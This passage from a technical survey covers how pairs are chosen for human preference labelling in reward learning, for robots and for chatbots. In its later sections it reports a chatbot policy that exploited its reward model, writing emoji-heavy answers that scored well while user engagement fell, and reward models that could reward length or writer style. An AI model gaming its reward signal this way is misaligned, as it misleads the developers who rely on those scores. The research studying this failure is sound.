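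- **Entropy** uses one reward model's prediction P and keeps the pairs with the highest −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P). This reaches its maximum of 0.69 at P = 0.5, so the rule picks the closest calls.
- **Greedy k-centre selection** ignores the reward model. It joins the states in both clips into one long list of numbers, which makes each pair a point in space. Starting from one pair, it repeatedly adds the pair furthest from all those chosen so far.
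- **Two hybrids** make a shortlist by disagreement or entropy, then apply k-centre selection to the shortlist.

The k-centre rule, which *B-Pref* calls "coverage-based", spreads labels over different situations. It doesn't measure how well those labels determine the reward of any policy, so it is closer to a rule for behavioural variety.

The table shows six candidate pairs for the one-legged robot, and the labeller has time to compare two of them. The position column replaces the long list of states with a single number.

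| Pair | Three models' predictions | Variance | Entropy (first model) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two nearly identical hops | 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.69 | 0 |
| B: fast, leaning hop and slow, upright hop | 0.70, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.087 | 0.61 | 1 |
| C: hop and squat | 0.80, 0.30, 0.95 | 0.077 | 0.50 | 2 |
| D: hop and flailing | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 | below 0.0001 | 0.06 | 4 |
| E: two clips of twitching | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.69 | 6 |
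| F: slide and somersault | 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.0006 | 0.33 | 10 |

Disagreement selects B and C, while entropy selects A and E. If k-centre selection starts from D, it adds F, the pair furthest from D. With a shortlist of three, the disagreement hybrid shortlists B, C and E, then starts from B and adds E, because C is too close to B. The entropy hybrid selects A and E, the same pairs as entropy alone.

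Entropy is a poor criterion for choosing pairs because it is high whenever the reward model predicts about 0.5, which can happen for two reasons. The clips may be nearly identical hops, in which case the model learns almost nothing from the answer. Or they may have real differences that cancel out, as with a fast hop and an equally good upright one. Disagreement between reward models usually distinguishes the two cases, because every model has to predict about 0.5 for clips that look the same.

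The k-centre rule uses both labels on pairs where the three models already agree. That would be worthwhile only if all three were wrong, for example about sliding.

### What happened in experiments

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that choosing pairs by uncertainty often seems to work better than choosing them at random. Results from individual experiments are less consistent.

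In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, then tested random selection instead. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues tried the same kind of ensemble on Atari, but it did not improve on uniform sampling and it slowed the reward model's updates, so they went back to uniform sampling.

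Lee and colleagues had better results in *PEBBLE*, with 1,400 labels and ten runs per rule. Both disagreement and entropy beat uniform sampling on the four-legged walking task, but neither helped on the two-legged walking task or with the running robot. On the robot-arm tasks, the choice of rule made little difference for closing a drawer or opening a window, but disagreement and entropy generally did better on the rest.

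*B-Pref* tested all six rules on the four-legged task, again with ten runs each and totals of 1,000 and 2,000 labels. The program requested 100 or 200 labels every 30,000 steps. Disagreement and entropy did best. The k-centre rule did no better than uniform sampling and made selection slower.

Task difficulty may explain part of this pattern. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE already matched a policy trained on the true reward, so on easier tasks a better choice of pairs could add little. But difficulty can't explain why choosing pairs by disagreement sometimes did worse than choosing them at random.

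### Why uncertainty can be a poor guide

One possible reason is that the ensemble's disagreement is a poor estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues used three reward models, each fitted to a random resample that leaves out about 37% of the labels. The models therefore have many labels in common and can make the same mistakes. If every labelled pair fits both a reward for speed and a reward for bending the knee, all three models might learn to reward bending. They would then agree about the hop and the squat, so the rule would not select that pair, even though a label for it could correct them.

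Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation. Ideally, they would choose pairs by the expected value of information, which is how much an answer would improve the agent on average. Lee and colleagues explain in *PEBBLE* that nobody can compute this in practice, because it requires averaging over all the behaviour that the updated policy might produce. Choosing pairs whose answers are uncertain is a substitute, but those answers don't always help improve the agent.

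Another possible reason is repetition within a batch. The program chooses 100 or 200 pairs before it receives any of the answers, so the most uncertain pairs may be nearly identical comparisons. The hybrids in *B-Pref* should have reduced this repetition, but they did worse than disagreement or entropy alone, perhaps because of how they measure distance. Two recordings of the same hop, half a stride apart, differ at every step, so the k-centre rule counts them as different behaviour. Swapping the order of the two clips in a pair also changes the pair's position in the distance measure, even though the comparison is the same.

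Choosing pairs by disagreement may also favour those too close for people to judge. *S-EPOA* gives an argument for this based on the shape of the logistic function. Suppose three reward models predict differences in return of −1, 0 and 1 for one pair, and 3, 4 and 5 for another. They disagree equally about the returns of both pairs. But the logistic function turns the first predictions into probabilities of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, with a variance of 0.036, and the second into 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, with a variance of 0.0003. Selecting for high variance in these probabilities therefore strongly favours the first pair, whose predicted returns are closer.

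The proof assumes that each reward model's errors on the two clips are independent and have the same spread for every clip. Independence is unlikely for clips that look alike, because a model that overrates one will probably overrate the other too. The argument therefore applies better to pairs that are close in return but look different, and those pairs can be very informative about trade-offs between features.

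Whether close pairs help or hurt also depends on which answers the labeller is allowed to give. *B-Pref* includes a scripted labeller that marks a pair as a tie when the difference in return is less than 10% of the policy's average return over a clip of that length. Choosing pairs by disagreement or entropy produced more ties with this labeller than the other selection rules did, but still led to higher returns.

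The scripted labeller in *S-EPOA* instead answers at random when the full trajectories behind the two clips have similar returns. On a two-legged running task, with the widest margin for guessing, only 24% of the pairs chosen by disagreement were far enough apart to avoid a guess. Random answers are wrong half the time, so about 38% of the labels were wrong. People also have to guess on close pairs if they can't say "equal" or skip.

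### Rules that look for pairs people can tell apart

Mu and colleagues designed S-EPOA to avoid such guesses. After the skill training described earlier, a separate network R estimates the return of each skill under the current reward model. For clips from skills z₀ and z₁, the score is

(1 + |R(z₀) − R(z₁)|) · (1 + variance of the ensemble's predictions)

The program rescales the difference in returns and the variance to between 0 and 1, adds 1 to each, and multiplies them to get a score. It then labels the pairs with the highest scores. A pair with the maximum variance but no difference in returns between the skills scores 1 × 2 = 2. A pair with 0.6 on both measures ranks higher, with a score of 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56.

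This let the labeller tell apart 46% of pairs on the two-legged running task, up from 24%, and 48% for the running robot, up from 33%. The share rose much less for the four-legged robot, from 36% to 38% when walking and from 25% to 29% when running.

The test that isolates the selection rule used four-legged running, with the same skill training beforehand for both rules. S-EPOA's rule led to higher returns than disagreement did. Fewer wrong labels can explain at most part of this, since a rise from 25% to 29% reduces the share of wrong labels from about 37% to 36%. The rule may also have helped by comparing more varied skills.

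S-EPOA also relies on extra training data. It cuts shorter clips out of the labelled pairs and automatically labels other pairs when the reward model is very confident. Without these additions, S-EPOA and the PEBBLE-based methods in the comparison had similar problems.

S-EPOA works only when the skill that produced each clip is known, so it can't choose from ordinary recordings. Mu, Hu and colleagues developed CLARIFY for recordings without that information. It learns from the pairs that labellers skip as well as the ones they answer.

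1. A network turns each clip into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Training pushes the two clips of an answered pair apart and pulls the two clips of a skipped pair together.
2. A second part of the training loss takes two answered pairs at a time. It moves the two preferred clips closer to each other, moves the two rejected clips closer to each other, and separates the preferred clips from the rejected ones. A hundred answers give 4,950 such combinations, which helps when labels are few.
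3. For each candidate pair, the program measures the distance between the two embeddings. It uses past answers to estimate how often people can judge pairs at that distance.
4. It keeps candidates at random, with a higher chance for distances where clear answers are more common. A distance at which 80% of pairs were clear gets nearly three times the weight of one at which 60% were.
5. From the remaining candidates, it picks the pairs with the most disagreement.

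Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY on seven robot-arm tasks, with six runs per task and a scripted labeller that skipped close pairs. At a skip rate of 0.5, the average success rate was 58%, compared with 46% for OPRL, an earlier method that selects by disagreement. At 0.7, the figures were 55% and 40%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 87% of the time. These results compare complete methods, so they don't measure the effect of selection alone. The human trial described earlier is more direct evidence that the rule finds pairs people can judge, because people answered more of CLARIFY's pairs than of those chosen by disagreement.

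Both rules could go too far and use labels on obvious pairs, such as a hop and flailing, though both also take disagreement into account, which should limit this. But neither rule favours two equally good hops in different styles. In S-EPOA, the difference in predicted return doesn't make such a pair more likely to be chosen, and CLARIFY moves the clips' embeddings closer together if labellers skip the pair.

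### Choosing pairs that matter to the best policy

Even if the reward model is uncertain about a pair and people can judge it easily, the pair may be irrelevant to the best policy. For fixed recordings, where QPA's recent clips aren't available, *OPRIDE* chooses pairs that affect which behaviour looks best in the long run.

It fits several reward models to the labels so far. For each one, it uses the recordings to train a value function, which predicts long-term reward rather than the reward within a clip. Write Vᵢ and Vⱼ for two of these value functions. The program picks the trajectories A and B that maximise

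|(Vᵢ(A) − Vⱼ(A)) − (Vᵢ(B) − Vⱼ(B))|

Suppose Vᵢ gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 5, while Vⱼ gives A 4 and B 9. The score is |6 − (−4)| = 10. A is 5 higher than B under Vᵢ and 5 lower under Vⱼ, so an answer will count against one of the two value functions. A third trajectory, C, has a value of 12 under Vᵢ and 6 under Vⱼ. The two functions' values differ by 6 for both A and C, but C is 2 higher than A under both, so the score for A and C is 0.

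Unlike disagreement, this rule can give a high score to a pair even when the value functions predict the same answer. If one value function puts A ahead by 5 and another puts it ahead by 15, the score is again 10. The theoretical version of OPRIDE first discards every policy that could not be the best under any plausible reward, but the practical version leaves out this step.

*OPRIDE* compares three selection rules with only ten labels per task. The policy was trained the same way for all three, and the scores are averages over five runs.

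| Robot-arm task | Random | Disagreement | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a bin | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Pressing a button, with a wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Closing a door | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Closing a tap | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Inserting a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reaching | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

Choosing pairs by disagreement beat random selection on three tasks and lost on four. OPRIDE's rule did best on all seven, but its average lead over random selection falls from 25 points to 13 if peg insertion and sweeping are excluded.

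In a wider comparison of complete methods on ten robot-arm tasks, OPRIDE averaged 65, IDRL 57 and OPRL 30. IDRL is an earlier method that also chooses pairs for what they reveal about the best policy. Since it also scored well above OPRL, the benefit of choosing pairs this way is less likely to depend on the details of OPRIDE's formula.

The rule requires a new set of value functions after every answer. That is manageable with ten labels, but a person labelling hundreds of pairs may have to wait between them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this waiting time among the drawbacks to consider when choosing a rule.

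Feng and colleagues introduced DUO in 2025. According to *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it chooses pairs that are informative, different from one another and close to the current policy's behaviour. These criteria address repetition and irrelevance, but not whether a person can tell the two clips apart.

### How long a clip should be

With longer clips, each label covers more behaviour. A label comparing two 50-step clips constrains the rewards of 100 steps, while a label comparing two single steps constrains only two. But the label on the longer clips doesn't show which of their steps were good or bad.

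Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. On the robot tasks, matching the results from clips with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons. Each extra frame probably adds less partly because neighbouring frames show nearly the same situation.

Clip length also changes the gap in total reward between two clips. If one gait earns 0.05 more reward per step than another, two single steps differ by only 0.05, too little for a reliable answer. Two 50-step clips differ by 2.5, which is close to the most informative gap for a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry formula. At 200 steps the gap is 10, and the labeller's answer is almost certain.

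Clip length also affects labelling time. Christiano and colleagues noticed that people needed a while to understand what was happening even in a short clip, whereas for longer clips the time rose roughly in line with the length. They chose the shortest clips for which time was roughly in line with length. Suppose a pair takes two seconds to judge per second of clip length, with a minimum of three seconds. A pair of 1.5-second clips then takes three seconds, the same as a pair of 0.2-second clips. A pair of five-second clips takes ten seconds, long enough to judge three of the 1.5-second pairs.

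Earlier work on simpler tasks asked people to compare whole trajectories. The 2017 experiments used about 100 times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time.

Clips can also be too short for people to follow, a problem scripted labellers don't have. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing.

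Even so, longer clips can help with scripted labels. In *PEBBLE*, they worked better than single steps on the four-legged walking task, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the extra context. There is no standard length, even for robot-arm tasks from the same benchmark, where *PEBBLE* used 10 steps, *B-Pref* 25 and *OPRIDE* 50.

In *LEMUR*, Adikari and colleagues varied both the clip length and the selection rule, using the same running robot and two scripted labellers as in their test of exploration. They compared clips of 50, 35 and 1 steps over five runs, with 300 labels from each labeller. Policies trained with the shorter clips learned faster at first but stopped improving by about 200,000 training steps. The policy trained with 50-step clips then overtook them and kept improving.

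In a separate test, they replaced uniform sampling with entropy-based sampling, choosing from ten times as many candidates. Entropy-based sampling consistently did better, but the gain was small compared with the effect of clip length. They conclude that the amount of behaviour in each query matters significantly more than which clips the program selects.

That conclusion comes from one task and one alternative to uniform sampling. The comparison is also uneven. Lengthening the clips from 1 step to 50 increases the footage in 300 pairs from 600 steps to 30,000, which is a much bigger change than switching from random pairs to uncertain ones. According to the published algorithm, the pairs also came from the exploration phase before labelling began, so neither sampling method could have included the more skilled behaviour that appeared later.

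The scripted labellers also judged 50 steps as quickly as one, which people can't do. In a small trial with human labels, two of the researchers each judged 200 pairs of 50-step clips in under 30 minutes, or less than nine seconds per pair. To find the best clip length, a test with people would need to give each length the same labelling time rather than the same number of labels.

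## The same choice when the clips are language-model answers

Developers train chatbots with much the same loop as simulated robots, but the labeller compares two written answers to a prompt instead of two clips. The language model being trained is the policy. Answers from weaker or earlier models correspond to random clips or clips from checkpoints.

The correspondence isn't exact, because an untrained robot flails, while a language model has already trained on a huge amount of text before anyone compares its answers. Even its first answers are coherent, so labellers can judge them without an exploration phase.

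Both answers also usually respond to the same prompt, so labellers rarely compare a good poem with a bad recipe. Scores on different prompts are therefore hard to compare, as are the scores of random and trained clips when no pair contains one of each. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that Meta's developers had this problem with their social chatbots. The developers wanted to find the prompts that their model handled badly, but a low average score was an unreliable sign because it often reflected the length of the conversation or the style of the answers.

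### Refreshing the comparisons

Anthropic collected comparisons of helpfulness in three stages, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The last column of the table shows how often a reward model trained on data from all three stages agreed with held-out labels from each stage.

| Source of the answers | Comparisons | Accuracy |
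|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several answers (usually 16), according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

Bai and colleagues refreshed the data because their reward models became less reliable at high scores. To test this, they split the comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half, then trained a policy on one and scored its answers with both. The two sets of scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores. They attributed the gap to a shortage of labels on high-scoring answers. The newest policy could supply more of these answers for people to label.

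A controlled experiment supported them. One policy used a reward model fitted to about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage, and another used a reward model fitted to the same number drawn equally from all three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. However, Bai and colleagues think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been more accurate as well as more relevant. The mixture also kept many older answers, so the experiment is better evidence for adding new comparisons than for discarding old ones.

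Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives, much as a robot policy settles on one gait. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by showing labellers answers from several versions of the model at once.

Their data on harmful requests had a different gap. Crowdworkers tried to provoke bad answers and picked the more harmful of each pair to continue the conversation, so the comparisons contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. These policies scored near the top of the harmlessness range in the labelled data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. To fix this, the team proposed having labellers choose the best answer instead of the worst.

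Meta also collected comparisons every week for the chatbots described in *Llama 2* (2023), eventually gathering more than a million. The paper's stated reason for collecting them weekly was that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on. The two answers in each pair came from different variants of the chat model.

As the models improved, the pairs became harder to judge. Labellers marked a growing share of their choices "negligibly better" or "unsure", and fewer "significantly better". The reward model for helpfulness was right on 80.7% of the pairs with a significant difference but only 54.7% of those with a negligible one. Drawing pairs from the latest policy therefore used more and more labels on pairs that the reward model could barely learn to predict.

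Those close pairs may still be useful for training. Nie and colleagues asked three people to judge each pair in a sample of user conversations and used some of the pairs to train reward models. On test pairs where all three agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%, whether the training labels were unanimous or came from one randomly chosen person. On test pairs with only one person's label, accuracy rose by at most about one percentage point. Contested labels were good enough for training but a poor test of what the reward model had learned.

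### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

Nie and colleagues also measured how well a reward model performs as the chatbot changes. They fitted four reward models to labels collected up to different dates in late 2024, then tested each on every batch. The table shows accuracy on pairs from recorded conversations.

| Labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
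|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points within a month. When labellers instead chatted with the characters and judged each reply as it came, the model's accuracy on the later batches was 50% to 51%, no better than guessing. The prompts and the product also changed between batches, so newer answers explain only part of the fall.

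Adding new labels barely affected accuracy on the old batches, which is a good reason to keep old labels. Developers differ on this. The Llama 2 team saw no harm from public comparisons of other models' answers, so it kept even those, and suggested that they might make the reward model harder to exploit. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for image tasks, the team kept only recent batches and dropped those too far from the current model, but the team trained that model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

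*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that a reward model would depend on which answers people compare, even with unlimited labels. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three preferences, so the best fit depends on which pairs come up most often. A network that reads both answers and predicts which one people will choose avoids this problem in principle, although with limited data it will still be more accurate on familiar kinds of pairs. Nie and colleagues used both kinds of network to evaluate new versions of their chatbot, but trained the chatbot on single-answer scores.

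One of those versions shows how a reward model can mislead developers. Meta wanted its chatbots to be more engaging. On prompts from users, the reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, it scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released the new version, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The new version also used emojis far more often. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that the policy has started to exploit the reward model.

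### New answers without new labels

Weekly labelling is expensive, so developers often generate new answers and score them with an existing reward model. Papers on language models call this "online" training, although nobody labels the new answers. The theory and experiments on it are about which answers a policy should train on, so they are only indirect evidence about which answers people should compare.

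In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) contrast this approach with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. They measure coverage by dividing the probability that a policy gives an answer by the probability that the starting model gives it. They assume the starting model wrote the labelled answers, so a high ratio means the policy relies on answers that were rarely labelled.

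Global coverage requires a limit on this ratio for every possible policy, while local coverage requires it only for policies close to the starting model. Song and colleagues measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio over the policy's own answers. They prove that methods like DPO need global coverage to guarantee a good policy, but that local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning with a penalty on the KL divergence.

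Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always gave this answer would have a ratio of 1,000 and a KL divergence of 6.9. If the penalty keeps the divergence below 1, the policy can give the answer at most about 22% of the time, for a ratio of about 220.

DPO can go wrong because its loss depends only on the answers in the labelled pairs. Say the starting model writes answers A and B equally often and never writes C, and labellers prefer A to B 75% of the time. With DPO's scaling constant set to 1, the loss is lowest whenever the policy writes A three times as often as B. This is true of a policy that writes A 75% of the time and B 25%, but also of one that writes A 3% of the time, B 1% and C 96%, even though nobody has judged C. A KL penalty calculated on the policy's own answers rules out the second policy, because writing C at all makes the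 divergence infinite.

Song and colleagues therefore added such a penalty to DPO. The combined method did better than DPO alone on summarization and general chat tests, without new labels.

The penalty protects less against very rare answers. If the starting model gives an answer once in a million attempts, a policy with a divergence of 1 can still give it about 9.5% of the time, a ratio of about 95,000. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't guarantee a small ratio, so they have to assume local coverage separately.

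In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when fresh answers help. They fitted a reward model once, then varied how recently the policy had written the answers used to train it. In one artificial task, the shortest answers were best, but the starting model rarely wrote very short ones. Training on fresher answers made the policy's answers shorter. In another task, the best answers were of average length, which the starting model already tended to produce, and freshness made little difference.

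For a third task, they cut 95% of the labelled answers to mostly short lengths, so that the labels covered answers very different from the starting model's. Shorter answers were again better. Freshness helped here too, with a larger effect on how fast the predicted reward rose. It also helped in a more realistic test with a small language model, where another reward model supplied the labels in place of people.

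These results suggest that fresh answers are most useful when the policy still needs to improve a lot. They don't show that people need to label those answers. The equal-sized comparison by Bai and colleagues is better evidence of that need, even though its labellers changed.

In a more recent test, Nie and colleagues varied the prompts. They trained copies of one chatbot by reinforcement learning, taking the prompts from conversations with either its latest version or earlier versions. A prompt from the middle of a conversation includes the chatbot's previous replies, so old conversations put the chatbot in situations it would no longer create. With the newer conversations, engagement per active user was 10.6% higher and the breadth of engagement across users was 1.6% higher.

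Recent theoretical work also combines existing comparisons with a search for useful new ones. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues start with comparisons that may be biased or come from an unreliable labeller, then collect new ones to identify the best policy. Their method beat existing ones in simulations and on image generation, where new comparisons are easier to interpret than in a long conversation.

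### Learning from two weak answers

A comparison can be useful even if neither answer is good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to prefer a weak model's answers to those of an even weaker one. They used DPO and a program that always labelled the larger model's answer as better. The table gives average scores on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. Before this training, the model scored 57.2.

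| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | Score of preferred writer | Score of rejected writer | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |

In the first two rows, the model started out better than both models that wrote the compared answers, and it still improved. The score in the third row is slightly higher than the 63.0 that the same model reached with comparisons judged by the large model GPT-4o, in which most answers came from much stronger models. The result resembles that of T-REX, in which a policy trained on ranked demonstrations outperformed the best of them.

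Geng and colleagues explain this with a proof for simple linear classifiers. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The difference between the teachers points partly towards the correct classifier, even if both are worse than the student. It also includes the teachers' mistakes, but when there are many features, these are usually unrelated to the student's own. The student can improve for a while, but training for too long would teach it the teachers' mistakes.

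A simpler experiment shows how far the student can go past the preferred answers. A model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer was trained to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. Afterwards, it wrote 81 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. When the original model was instead trained to imitate the three-heading answers, its average fell to 4.4. No pair included an answer with too many headings, so the data didn't show where to stop. A reward model fitted to the same pairs could make the same mistake, much as Tien and colleagues' reward model did when it rewarded a spinning arm.

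Geng and colleagues also tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models of different sizes. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. The trained model generally improved as the average gap between the paired models' ratings grew to about 0.55 points, and wider gaps brought no further benefit. Two pairings made the trained model worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the largest Qwen model and the rejected answers from another large one. DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely, and the researchers suspect this does the most damage when both are much better than the trained model's own answers.

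Picking the most extreme answers from a single model doesn't reliably help either. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes a common method that samples many answers to each prompt, scores them and pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest. As the number of samples grew, results fluctuated in one setting and got worse in another, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer that the scorer overrates, which the method then picks as the good one.

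These experiments trained policies directly on the pairs, so they can't show which gap is best for fitting a reward model. They do suggest that having a large enough gap matters more than making it as large as possible.

### Recognising who wrote an answer

If one model always writes the preferred answer, a reward model can predict every label by recognising which model wrote each answer. If the stronger model's answers are both more accurate and longer, a reward for length fits the comparisons as well as a reward for accuracy does, just as knee bending fitted the hopping clips. A policy trained on the length reward could then score higher by writing longer answers that are no more accurate.

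The pairs used by Geng and colleagues are the clearest case of this risk, because who wrote each answer determines its label. When they had GPT-4o judge one set of these pairs, it agreed with 80.5% of the labels, and training on its judgements gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels. The original labels were good enough for these tests. But this doesn't rule out learning from the writer's style, because who wrote the answer still predicts four-fifths of GPT-4o's labels, and there was no separate reward model to examine.

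A more direct test would use pairs of answers written by the same model, so that recognising the writer gives no clue. This would also be closer to how the reward model is used, since during reinforcement learning the reward model mostly distinguishes between answers from one policy. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) warns that a reward model trained on other models' answers can't be expected to work well on answers from the model being trained. For the same reason, Llama 2's pairs of answers from closely related variants probably carry less risk than pairs from very different models.

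Developers can also remove some of the clues from the data. Nie and colleagues filter out pairs whose answers differ too much in length or number of emojis, and they compare preferred and rejected answers for other differences in style. One bias they found was that their reward model favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. Adding comparisons to correct this, along with changing the chatbot's other training data, cut replies in the wrong language from 75% to 1.5% on a hard test set. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the added comparisons.

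A reward model can also misjudge answers from an unfamiliar writer. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a researcher's answer about US presidential elections that confidently gave the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored it much higher than an answer that admitted ignorance. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because the training comparisons contained only answers written by language models.

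### Using a reward model with a different policy

Developers who don't want to collect their own comparisons can download a reward model and choose it by its benchmark score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on RewardBench, then the main benchmark, tended to produce worse policies.

In its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four on most of the 1,865 prompts. Malik and colleagues tested in two ways whether the scores predict usefulness.

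They first had the language model Tülu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each question in a separate set, then had each of 113 reward models choose the best answer to each question. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model by reinforcement learning. Its average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60, as long as they suited the language model. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores often failed to improve the language model.

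Results dropped most when the reward model was built on a different starting model from the policy's. This happened even when the reward model came from Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy from Tülu 3, which descend from the same original model. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't eliminate this drop. Results also dropped, though by less, when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts from the policy's.

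Choosing among 16 answers is probably more forgiving than reinforcement learning because it can make any answer at most 16 times as likely as before. Coverage, measured by Song and colleagues' ratio, therefore stays within a factor of 16 of the starting model. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, so it can move the policy to answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. But this difference doesn't explain why a shared starting model helps. The Llama 2 team built its reward models from its chat models so that both would have the same knowledge. Otherwise, a reward model might fail to recognise a made-up fact and favour it.

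Malik and colleagues didn't vary the source of the compared answers alone, so their results can't separate the effect of unfamiliar answers from that of a different starting model. Older evidence suggests that training can still work when the answers came from a different model than the one being trained. Nearly all of Bai and colleagues' comparisons came from models with 52 billion parameters, yet policies less than a fiftieth of that size still improved when trained with the resulting reward models, though training was less stable for the smaller policies.

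For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues recommend training a new reward model with the same method as a high-scoring one, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself. A developer would start from a model in the policy's family and use prompts like those in the policy's training.
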